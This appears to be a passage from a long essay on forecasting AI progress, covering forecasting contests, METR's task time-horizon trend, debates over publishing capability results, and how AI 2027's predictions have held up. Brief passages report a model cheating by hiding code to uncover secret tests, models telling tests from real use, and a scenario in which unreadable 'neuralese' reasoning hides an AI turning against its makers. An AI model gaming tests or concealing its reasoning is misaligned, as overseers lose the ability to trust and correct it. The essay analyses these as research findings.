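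Steinhardt made his own forecasts for the second year, and his *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports a different result. The best MATH score in June 2023 was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU result was at his 66th. A good forecaster's results should usually fall near the middle, as these did. He ranked himself about equal with the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, followed by the AI specialists from the 2022 tournament, then its superforecasters, then Hypermind. Because the tournament had asked about 2024 rather than 2023, he had to judge its participants against Metaculus's newer forecasts.

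Steinhardt thought experts did better this time partly because they made formal predictions and had some incentive to be right. When he judged experts' forecasts the year before, he was mostly thinking of remarks made in hallways. If he is right, some of the accuracy that seems to come from expertise comes from effort.

He also checked the reasons behind his forecast. He had listed ways MATH scores might rise, including bigger models and better step-by-step reasoning, and most of them happened. But he had forgotten that developers would train bigger models on more text. He had also overlooked the possibility that the next record-setting model would have less specialised training in mathematics than Minerva, which it did. These mistakes had opposite effects on his forecast, which helped make the total about right. His list was a small forecast of mechanisms, and making it took a working knowledge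 of published methods, which is much less than a design for the winning system.

Some of the specialists' advantage may have come from following the news. In their first answers to the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 5% chance to a MATH score above 55% in 2024. Minerva had already scored 50.3% by mid-2022, but many superforecasters had apparently not taken it into account. The specialists were more likely to have heard of Minerva, but anyone could have read the announcement without understanding how to train the model.

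### Contests and panels since 2025

More recent forecasts of benchmark scores have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of 421 people, most of whom found it through an AI newsletter or the newsletter's social media posts. About three quarters said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Respondents predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, would be 40% by the end of 2025, and it was 40.7%. On RE-Bench, which tests AI on machine-learning research tasks and where 1 is the level of human experts, they predicted 1.1 and the result was 1.13.

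The forecasters predicted a top score of 62% on a cybersecurity test, but the best model scored 82%. They guessed too low partly because they thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores. On a programming test, they predicted 88% and the result was about 81%. Their largest error was predicting that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have combined annual revenue of $16 billion, when the figure was $30.4 billion.

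Few of these forecasters could have known the methods that companies would use by December, but they knew the current scores and had seen how quickly scores on earlier benchmarks rose. Their forecasts also improved after OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%, although OpenAI didn't explain how to reproduce that score. Their median forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high after it.

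In the same survey, people who expected AI to outperform humans at every task only after 2030 forecast the benchmarks slightly better than people who expected this by 2030, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 model had underestimated algorithmic progress, came third overall.

Since June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a standing group that includes AI scientists, people in industry, economists and policy researchers. The Institute also asks superforecasters and the public the same questions. In one survey, the median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 14% of the problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a hard programming test, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%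 soon after the survey closed.

By the spring of 2026, superforecasters had come to expect faster progress than experts did on some questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey held in April and May. One question was when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median superforecaster answered 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

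Another question asked how long a task AI would be able to do at that success rate by the end of 2026. The best figure when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. Experts predicted 3.4 hours and superforecasters 3.5. Before the survey closed, METR, the organisation that runs the test, reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the increase that both groups expected by the end of the year had therefore happened in under three weeks. Similarly, Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that the newsletter's January forecast for the length of software tasks AI could do already looked much too low by early March.

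The two groups have also moved closer on how much AI will matter. The panel rates AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where credit cards are level 7, electricity is 8 and agriculture is 9. In nine months, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. In 2022, four months of argument had hardly changed anybody's mind. Watching AI improve seems to have changed minds more, though the panel was a different group and answered mostly different questions.

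The two groups now nearly agree on when AGI will arrive. Assuming it arrives this century, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The Institute defined AGI as a system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. But it asked when most of the panel would agree that such a system existed, so that the question could be scored. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticises a panel question for combining beliefs about AI progress with beliefs about the panel in this way. Someone who expects AGI in 2035 could honestly answer 2045 if they think economists will be slow to admit that it exists.

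### One group of researchers, two dates

Nobody can yet score forecasts of AGI, but we can check whether they are consistent. In a survey that Katja Grace and colleagues published in 2017, AI researchers gave a median of 45 years until machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Other researchers in the same survey were asked about every occupation instead, and gave a median of 122 years. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and the two medians should have been close together rather than 77 years apart.

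At least one of these medians must be badly wrong, and the researchers evidently made that error despite their skill at building neural networks. Their work training models seldom requires them to predict when something will happen decades from now, whereas weather forecasters make predictions routinely and learn the next day whether they were right.

Someone who thinks that forecasting an AI capability requires knowing how to build it could reply that none of these researchers knew how to build AGI, so there was no reason to expect them to date it well. That is a fair reply, but it means that surveys of AI experts, like most of the contests, don't sample people who know how to build what they are forecasting.

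### What would count as support

LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the panel's second survey, included 277 experts: 63 computer scientists, 57 people working in industry, and 157 economists and think-tank researchers. Even those in industry may know nothing about the next model at OpenAI or Google, so comparing these experts with superforecasters mostly shows whether following AI closely improves forecasts.

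People with better information sometimes stay out of contests. A person who took part in both the Hypermind contest and the 2022 tournament withdrew from the MMLU question because they had learned GPT-4's score months before the public did. Knowing only the score, they could have given a nearly perfect forecast without any idea of how OpenAI trained the model. If seeing a result is enough to make a reliable forecast, the forecaster doesn't strictly need to know how to build the system, although somebody must have known how in order to produce the result.

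There are also too few resolved questions to tell which group predicts better. Suppose specialists give a kind of event a 25% chance and superforecasters give it 10%, which are roughly their averages on the four AI questions. Suppose also that the specialists are exactly right. Each event that happens is evidence for the specialists, and each that doesn't is weaker evidence for the superforecasters. On average, it would take about 32 independent questions to establish odds of 20 to 1 in the specialists' favour. The 2022 tournament has supplied four, and they were not independent. More of its questions will resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, which specialists gave a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. Sarma and colleagues want frequent tournaments on questions that resolve within 6 to 24 months, with separate records for each type of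 forecaster. These would produce an answer much sooner.

Even many questions could mislead if all the forecasters make the same mistake. In 2022 both groups expected too little progress on AI, so the group that gave higher probabilities was bound to score better. Someone who knew nothing about AI and doubled the specialists' probabilities would have beaten them on all four questions.

A better test would use capabilities that depend on methods known to only a few people. It would compare their forecasts with those of AI researchers who don't know the methods and superforecasters who follow the news. If the requirement claim is true, only the people who know the methods will be reliable, and the others will do no better than a trend line or a guess. The claim would be false for capabilities of this kind if the other two groups were also reliable.

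The test would also have to separate knowing a method from having seen its results. Forecasters could answer once at the start, again after learning early scores, and a third time after reading how the system works. If their accuracy improved mainly at the last step, that would be good evidence that forecasting a capability requires knowing how to build it. AI companies could run such a test by asking staff on a project and staff elsewhere in the company to forecast the project's results before training begins.

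## METR's published trend in task length

A forecaster who has seen only the results of AI research, not the methods, can still look for a trend. The best-known one comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR measures the length of the tasks AI can do by the time a skilled person would need, and publishes the figures. Anyone can extend the trend, which makes it a good test of whether a forecast requires knowing how to build AI. METR's staff and advisers also had to judge whether publishing such figures would make AI come sooner.

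### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) measures the length of a task by how long it takes people to complete. Its 170 tasks are mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. Picking out the one file of a certain type from a list of four names takes a person about three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and making a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours. METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average, who made more than 800 attempts lasting 2,529 hours in total. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which gives one very slow person less influence than an ordinary average would. For 21 tasks, METR had no timings and used researchers' estimates.

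AI models then attempted each task about eight times, and METR fitted a curve to each model's successes and failures:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, p is the model's chance of completing it, and h and β are the numbers that make the curve fit best. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the model's "50% time horizon". β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. If the ratio is five, a model with a one-hour 50% horizon completes 80% of 12-minute tasks and 20% of five-hour tasks.

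A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. Models are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, and their chance of success varies between tasks of the same length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

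None of this requires METR to know how a company trained its model. The staff need access to the model, software that lets it use tools, and some skill at getting good work out of it, which they develop on a small set of practice tasks before the real test. A team could be very skilled at using a model without being able to train one.

### From one hour to 27

OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. When METR first published its results in March 2025, the leading model was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of about 55 minutes according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026). From GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the longest horizon doubled about every seven months.

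*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

Extending the original trend, in which task length doubled every seven months, would have put 27 hours around December 2027. Going from one hour to 27 takes log₂ 27, or about 4.75, doublings, which is 33 months at that rate. Public models got there in 20 months, about a year sooner. The original trend gave only about 7 hours for November 2026.

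The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different tasks. METR warned that the task set it was using in spring 2026 gave unreliable estimates above 16 hours because it contained too few long tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that when METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Because few tasks were still hard enough for models to fail, small choices in the analysis also had a larger effect on the estimates. METR (2026) corrected one modelling mistake that had raised its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to about a fifth and had affected those of older models less.

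But the difference in tasks would have to be very large to explain the whole gap. If the new tasks make horizons look twice as long as the old ones would have, the comparable figure is 13.5 hours, and the seven-month trend reaches that in May 2027, still half a year late. The growth rate is also less sensitive to errors in the human times than any single horizon is. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in those times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, whereas a consistent error in them could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which could also change the doubling time, but this possible bias has not been tested.

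The scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models had already passed the 2-to-30-minute range by March 2025, so the unevenness there can't explain why progress sped up afterwards. If anything, it made the earlier trend look faster than it was.

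### What would have predicted the faster rate

One possible answer uses only the recent part of the same data. Kwa and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, was clearly above the long-run trend, and thought that progress might have sped up in 2024. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt calculated separate doubling times for 2024 and for the first eight months of 2025. The table starts from a task length of one hour in March 2025 and projects it forward at each rate.

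| Models used to estimate the rate | Doubling time | Date for 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | about 7 months | December 2027 |
| 2024, as estimated by Greenblatt | 185 days | August 2027 |
| 2024, as estimated by Kwa and colleagues | 143 days | January 2027 |
| January to August 2025, as estimated by Greenblatt | 135 days | December 2026 |

Extending the last rate would have given a date only about a month late. Doing so required no knowledge of AI methods, but the forecaster would have had to trust eight months of data over six years. The two estimates for 2024 imply dates seven months apart, so short stretches of the curve are not a dependable guide by themselves. A forecaster needed some reason to think the speed-up was real and would last.

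Reinforcement learning was one mechanism that could explain the faster progress. Companies were using much more of it, and Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated mostly in programming and mathematics, where a program can easily check the answers. Anyone who followed AI news in early 2025 could have known about this mechanism, but that knowledge wasn't enough to train a model.

By reasoning about training methods, Greenblatt correctly expected progress to be faster than the trend, but the trend gave a much closer number. He had thought there were fairly compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, based on companies greatly expanding reinforcement learning and getting large training runs to work. He suggested that this might mean a horizon of 8 hours by August. GPT-5 reached 2 hours and 17 minutes, while the seven-month doubling trend gave about 1 hour and 40 minutes.

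*METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, used the same mechanism to predict a slowdown. It estimated that horizons were growing tenfold a year, doubling every 3.6 months, and expected slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of companies' compute and could no longer expand so quickly. In November 2026 METR still reported a doubling time of 3.6 months, though the slowdown may yet come in 2027.

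The best forecast here was hardly more than a trend line. In January 2026, Cotra started from the leading horizon of about five hours. Extending the long-run trend gave somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and she raised this to 24 because progress might have sped up. By March her forecast looked much too low, but the 27 hours that METR reported in November is close to her median of 24 and well inside her range of 15 to 40. The result is less impressive because the tasks changed, and the year isn't over. Cotra also knows far more about AI than most people do, though her calculation used almost none of that knowledge.

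So the claim that forecasting a capability requires knowing how to build it is weak when the forecast is of a measured quantity a year or two ahead. But a time horizon on METR's tasks isn't the same as a capability that people care about, and inferring the second from the first is harder. METR's new tests included work that requires judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful.

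*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons estimated from METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google had released about AI's work inside the two companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times longer than the horizon at OpenAI and 41 times longer than the one at Google. Some gap should be expected. When METR tested models on repairs to its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers, and the models' results were consistent with the contractors' times. A company's own engineers resemble the maintainers, so a horizon measured in their time should be several times shorter. Part of the gap is still unexplained, so, as with scaling laws, a forecaster can't date the arrival of an AI-run chemistry laboratory from the measured trend alone.

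### Christiano's case for publishing

METR began as ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit Paul Christiano founded. In 2023 the team asked him why he wanted it to share more. *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (Christiano, 2023) argued for publishing tests, their results and frank descriptions of what models do well and badly. He was even willing to include small improvements in the design of "agents", language models set up to carry out a series of steps, when these were hard to separate from the results. He accepted that all this might attract investment to AI, but his "wild guess" was that the benefits were 5 to 10 times larger than the harm from speeding AI up.

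The benefits came from keeping people from underestimating AI. A company that underestimates its model won't protect it well enough against theft. Even a careful company may wrongly assume that the model can't tell a test from real use. Christiano also thought that evidence of dangerous capabilities would influence governments more than investors, because the people most eager to build AI were already working about as hard as they could.

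If publishing results attracts money that speeds AI up by one day now, progress will be slower afterwards, because some of that money would have arrived later anyway and some easy improvements will already have been made. Christiano guessed that this slowdown would give back half a day, though he found anything from none to 0.9 of a day reasonable. He also thought that a day gained later, when researchers can study powerful systems and governments are paying attention, was worth about two days now, and perhaps many more. On those figures, the half day regained makes up for the day lost. If only a tenth of a day comes back, it makes up for a fifth of the loss.

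He also doubted that builders would learn much from published results. People who work with language models every day already have a sense of their strengths and weaknesses, so the results mostly inform everybody else. Several people also tend to think of a new technique at about the same time. Within two months of GPT-3's release, for example, users independently discovered that it did better when it wrote out its reasoning in steps.

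Later evidence has undermined one of the essay's arguments. Christiano thought agents might become as useful as people before they showed any serious "reward hacking", meaning getting a high score by cheating, and he gave this as a reason not to worry much about speeding agents up. METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model hid code in its practice submissions to uncover the secret tests. However, Christiano's estimate of 5 to 10 didn't rely on agents being safe, and he said it held without the argument about reward hacking.

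### Objections and replies

Those who want such information kept private point out that far more people and money go into building AI than into making it safe, so the builders will usually gain more from a finding that both groups can use. Presenting the finding as a warning doesn't help much, because people who hear that something is dangerously powerful also learn that it is powerful. On this view, almost anything a safety researcher publishes could be what Bostrom calls an attention hazard, even if the information was already public.

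Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers, engineers and businesspeople endlessly reposting METR's chart, and quotes an engineer at Google DeepMind who called the benchmark "many people's first introduction" to the idea that AI will matter a great deal. The chart may also give companies a target, because customers and investors have learned to look for longer horizons. Any task that a program can score could also serve as training material. But OpenAI had released o1, a model trained to reason by reinforcement learning, six months before METR's paper, so the chart can't have started the shift to this kind of training, which probably made horizons grow faster. No evidence has emerged that a company changed its training plans because of the chart.

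The other reply is that secrecy harms safety researchers more than it harms builders. One alignment researcher recalled in 2023 that agents built on language models had surprised many safety researchers, although a few who followed the field closely had seen them coming. Builders were discussing the subject openly, while people worried about safety kept quiet. The researcher still favoured keeping secrecy policies for now. The reply seems right for METR's horizons, because a company can test its own models before METR does, whereas an official or an academic may have no other source. It is less convincing for the test tasks, which a builder could use directly.

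In 2025 a related argument began over whether more work on timelines was worth doing. A campaigner for pausing AI development thought that people had known for at least two years that the danger was high and close, and that a plan that changes with every new forecast is too fragile to be good. The campaigner had seen people drop projects that would have had the most effect around 2029 and spend months looking for quicker ones, which were usually worse. An opponent replied that narrower estimates would improve many decisions, and that forecasts based on data had already persuaded people in government who would otherwise have ignored AI. In the end they disagreed mainly about who still needed persuading and how to persuade them.

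On METR's figures, a task horizon of 27 hours that doubles every 3.6 months would reach one working month (167 hours) around September 2027. If the doubling time returned to seven months, it would get there in about June 2028. The original paper put the date between mid-2028 and mid-2031. A nine-month delay could decide whether a safety team finishes a project in time but makes no difference to someone who wants development to stop today, so both could be right about how much the forecast matters.

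### What METR publishes and what it keeps back

METR's policy is to publish a model's time horizon once the model is public and staff have an estimate they can stand behind. By then, rivals can use the model, so they learn little from the number. METR also releases its data and analysis code but keeps some tasks private, and it tests open models on those tasks only through services that don't store the data. METR can't test every model, so a missing score isn't the kind of clue that Flyorov found in the missing physics papers.

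The team had been more guarded in 2023, when its first account of testing GPT-4 and Claude did not include the transcripts, the agents' design or any detailed discussion of what the agents did well or badly. Christiano thought the team should eventually release much more of this.

When METR examines a company's unreleased models or internal documents, the company can influence what METR publishes. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic could veto or redact METR's review of part of its August 2026 risk report. According to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes after Anthropic commented.

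In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that outside scientists can form their own views and judge the evaluators' work. Cotra, who now works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, also wants companies to copy one another's safety measures. Companies learn about rivals' work mainly from public papers and reports, because sharing details privately is socially and legally difficult. But a rival could also learn something about training models from a report detailed enough to explain how to monitor them.

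Anthropic has tried to avoid this by letting evaluators see information that the public can't. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. METR would publish its results but not information about compute and training, which was too sensitive to release. This made METR a trusted go-between, like Carol in Taylor's example, who hears the secret reasons and tells others how much weight they deserve.

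The arrangement soon produced a forecast-like number without most of the supporting evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, and Newsroom America reports its finding as a possible factor of two. Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information "could accelerate other AI developers", which is a version of the leak claim. The claim is plausible for details of how Anthropic uses AI in research, since a rival could copy them. But Anthropic would also want to hide such details for commercial reasons, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered. Naam called the redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress.

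METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and which findings depended on it. It also reported that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Outside critics might have helped with this if they had been able to see the evidence.

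## People who both forecast and build: AI 2027, Epoch AI and Mechanize

If forecasting AI and building it require much the same knowledge, people should be able to move easily between the two jobs, and forecasts by people who have done both should reveal more than most about how to build AI. Daniel Kokotajlo published a detailed forecast of AI, worked at OpenAI, and published a longer forecast, AI 2027, after leaving. Three researchers at Epoch AI moved from forecasting to building when they started Mechanize, a company that helps to automate work.

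### The 2021 essay

Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like* in August 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He wrote the most realistic history of 2022 he could, assumed that it had come true, wrote 2023 on that basis, and carried on to 2026. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades 35 predictions from the first three years:

| Year | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong |
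|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

The evaluation's own totals for the last two columns are each off by one. The counts are also rough, because the grader spent about an hour on them, relied mostly on intuition, and changed some scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, who works with Kokotajlo. The grader noticed that predictions about technology did better than those about society. Kokotajlo was close on the compute used for the largest training run of 2024. He wrongly expected the chip shortage to ease that year, and he expected AI propaganda to split the internet into separate political camps.

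In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) asked Daniel Kokotajlo how he had made his predictions. He said he had started from models that predict text and kept asking what the obvious next step was. Developers could train the models to write text, which would give them chatbots. The chatbots could write notes to themselves while working out an answer, and then several could call on one another and check one another's work. He projected the growth in model size using work by Cotra and others, and he thinks he was partly lucky with the exact years.

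This was a mechanism forecast made from public knowledge, since GPT-3's users were already prompting it to write out its reasoning. Kokotajlo needed to know what language models could do, but not how to train the systems he described.

He was also about right in expecting useful AI agents in 2025, but he thought developers would get them by training language models to play games such as Diplomacy. Companies instead trained them on mathematics, programming and web research. A team that had used the essay as a plan would have spent its money on the wrong training.

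OpenAI hired Kokotajlo for its policy team about a year later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that he was limited in what he could speculate about publicly while he worked there, and that his promised sequel on 2027 and beyond never appeared. Kokotajlo gave a different reason in the post introducing the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, writing that he had "chickened out" of publishing anything past 2026. Neither reason is the fear of leaks that kept people at MIRI silent.

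### How *AI 2027* is holding up

Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit. In April 2025 he, Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, uses its AI systems to speed up its research until, by the end of 2027, they are better than any human at every cognitive task. Kokotajlo and his colleagues thought 2027 was the most likely single year for this, although their medians were somewhat later. In one ending the company keeps racing and AI kills almost everyone in 2030, and in the other the company slows down and people survive.

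AI 2027 bases its scenario on trends, about 25 tabletop exercises, comments from more than 100 people, and "experience at OpenAI". Readers can't tell how much that experience contributed, or whether it included information OpenAI had not made public.

The authors have graded their predictions twice. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026) estimated that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace, while most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. In the scenario, AI advances from automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the pace, the 21 months from the scenario's publication to January 2027 become 32, so this advance would begin in late 2027 and end in mid-2029. The authors expected the growth of compute and research staff to slow, so they moved these dates back to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

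The 65% averages very different results. They expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above their forecast of $18 billion. They gave OpenBrain a lead of three to nine months over its rivals, but the gap between the leading American companies was two months at most. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gives 75%, which they considered a worse measure because nearly half of the predictions were about compute.

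By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the pace at 70 to 90%. It also listed predictions that had not come true. In the scenario, China merges its AI projects into one national effort in mid-2026, but this had apparently not happened, and a survey showed no increase in how much the American public was thinking about AI.

It would be better if someone other than the authors graded the predictions. *AI 2027 Tracker*, an independent website, gives each prediction a status such as "ahead" or "behind", but it uses the authors' grading as one reference point. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, had reason to be a tougher judge, because its forecasters had adapted the authors' model before publication and concluded that research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention would make superhuman coders take longer to arrive. A year later, one of those forecasters wrote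 that many of the specific predictions seemed "scarily close" to reality.

Kokotajlo's first forecast was, if anything, too cautious about what AI would be able to do, and his second has been too fast so far. Working at OpenAI evidently didn't make him precise about dates. But two forecasts are too few to show that it didn't help, especially since the second was harder to make. He told Collier that *AI 2027* includes more technological transitions than the 2021 essay did, including new architectures and AI that improves itself.

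### What a builder could learn from the scenario

The most technical part of *AI 2027* is set in March 2027, when OpenBrain makes two breakthroughs. The first is "neuralese". A language model that reasons in words passes its reasoning from one step to the next as tokens. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂ 100,000, or about 16.6 bits. Inside the model, the same reasoning is represented as a list of thousands of numbers. A list of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each can hold 65,536 bits, nearly 4,000 times as much. With neuralese, the model feeds that list back into itself without first turning it into words.

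AI 2027 credits the idea of neuralese to a 2024 paper by Hao and colleagues at Meta, and suggests that companies hadn't adopted it because it makes training less efficient. When a model trains on ordinary text, it can practise predicting every word of a sentence at once, because the sentence already exists. With neuralese it must finish each step before starting the next, which wastes expensive processors. Its guess is that better techniques will have made neuralese worth the cost by April 2027, but it doesn't describe them.

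The second breakthrough is iterated distillation and amplification. A company spends extra compute to get better answers from a model, for example by letting it think for longer or by running many copies and keeping the best result. It then trains a new model to give equally good answers without the extra compute, and repeats the process. Christiano and colleagues proposed a version of this method in 2018, and DeepMind had already used a similar loop to train its Go programs. A critic of the scenario pointed out that the 2018 paper tested the idea on only five narrow algorithmic tasks.

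| Method in the scenario | Already public | What a builder would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Neuralese | Meta's paper of 2024 | A way to train it efficiently |
| Iterated distillation and amplification | The 2018 proposal and DeepMind's Go programs | A reliable way to score work that has no clear right answer |
| Improved reinforcement learning | Proximal policy optimisation, which OpenAI published in 2017 | The improvement |
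| Training on text that earlier models wrote | Common practice by 2024 | A good way to filter the text |

Every method that the authors name was public, and the last column is the part that would have been worth money. The authors handle it by writing that OpenBrain has discovered better algorithms. This is what Popper's argument would lead one to expect, since they could describe the parts of the design that people already had and could only assert that somebody would find the rest. The scenario disclosed very little design-level knowledge, though it did pick two ideas out of thousands of published ones and present them as the ones that mattered. In Bostrom's terms, that makes it a possible attention hazard. (A passage on how spies might steal a trained model carries a similar risk for security.)

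*AI 2027* was meant to discourage researchers from using neuralese. In the scenario, the AI reasons in neuralese, which people can't read as they can English, so it is much harder to notice that the AI has turned against its makers. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the scenario to make it more engaging, hoped that researchers considering neuralese would remember it as the decision that doomed humanity, according to a collection of quotations from his blog that is also titled *AI 2027*. The scenario also states in a footnote that its writers were not hoping for a self-fulfilling prophecy. A company could still take the warning as a suggestion to use neuralese. Since Meta had already published the idea, the scenario probably changed how people felt about neuralese more than how many builders knew of it.

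### The dispute over the curve

AI 2027 came with a model of when AI would match the best human programmers at any coding task. In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the model. Most of the dispute was about METR's time horizons and how their growth would change. The model assigned about 40% probability to steady doubling and about 40% to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

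If the first doubling takes four months, the next takes 3.6 and the one after that 3.24. Infinitely many doublings take 4 / (1 − 0.9), or 40 months, so a forecast starting in March 2025 gives an infinite time horizon in July 2028. The starting horizon does not appear in this calculation, so the date is the same whether a model can start with 15-minute tasks or 15-second tasks. Much of the forecast came from the choice of this curve, which the METR data couldn't justify. titotal drew two accelerating curves that both fitted the data closely. By 2030, one had become infinite, while the other had only reached tasks that take a few months.

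titotal found other problems. The model used exactly 15 minutes as the starting horizon in every simulation, although METR's estimate had wide error bars. Even the "exponential" version sped up, because the authors added a separate boost from AI helping with research. And a graph they had promoted on social media didn't match what the model produced.

Kokotajlo and Lifland agreed about the graph, promised to clarify several explanations, and paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They dropped one of their arguments for the superexponential curve but kept the curve itself. They argued that an AI able to do tasks that take a person 100 years would probably need little more to do tasks that take 1,000, whereas going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks might be hard. They also thought that any forecast of AGI has to rely on intuition for some of its numbers, and that publishing a flawed model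 at least lets others see those numbers. One reader replied that if the result depends so heavily on numbers chosen by intuition, the forecasters might as well draw the graph by hand.

In the following months, the team's revisions moved the model's median back by about a year and a half. Lifland's own median for a superhuman coder had been 2030 from the start, later than the model's December 2028, because he distrusted the model. In August 2026 he thought 2030 looked closer to right. He told Filan (2026), in *50*, an episode of an AI safety podcast, that the team had used the timeline model mainly to explain their reasoning and had not derived the story from it. Moving the story to 2028 or 2029, he said, would have taken a great deal of rewriting.

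METR's later figures count against the steep curve so far. If the first doubling takes four months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the last, one hour in March 2025 doubles 6.6 times in twenty months, to about 95 hours. Steady four-month doubling gives 32 hours. METR reported up to 27 hours, though on different tasks. This doesn't rule out a later acceleration, and the main argument for the steep curve was always about much longer tasks.

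Their August 2026 model relies less on time horizons. The input they prefer is "uplift", meaning how many times faster a company's programmers work with AI than without it. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the amount above 1 doubles every five months, and that a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI once uplift reached about 20. The amount above 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings. That is 21 months, so the forecast is May 2028. If uplift was already 4, as Anthropic's employees estimated in an internal survey, the date is September 2027. If it was 1.2, the upper figure from a METR study, the date is May 2029.

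To narrow that range, a forecaster needs better information from inside the companies about how fast people work, not about how to train a model. The forecast draws on the Anthropic survey and a private estimate by Ryan Greenblatt. An engineer at one of these companies might know how to build the next model and still misjudge uplift, because people who use AI tools often overestimate how much time they save.

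### From Epoch AI to Mechanize

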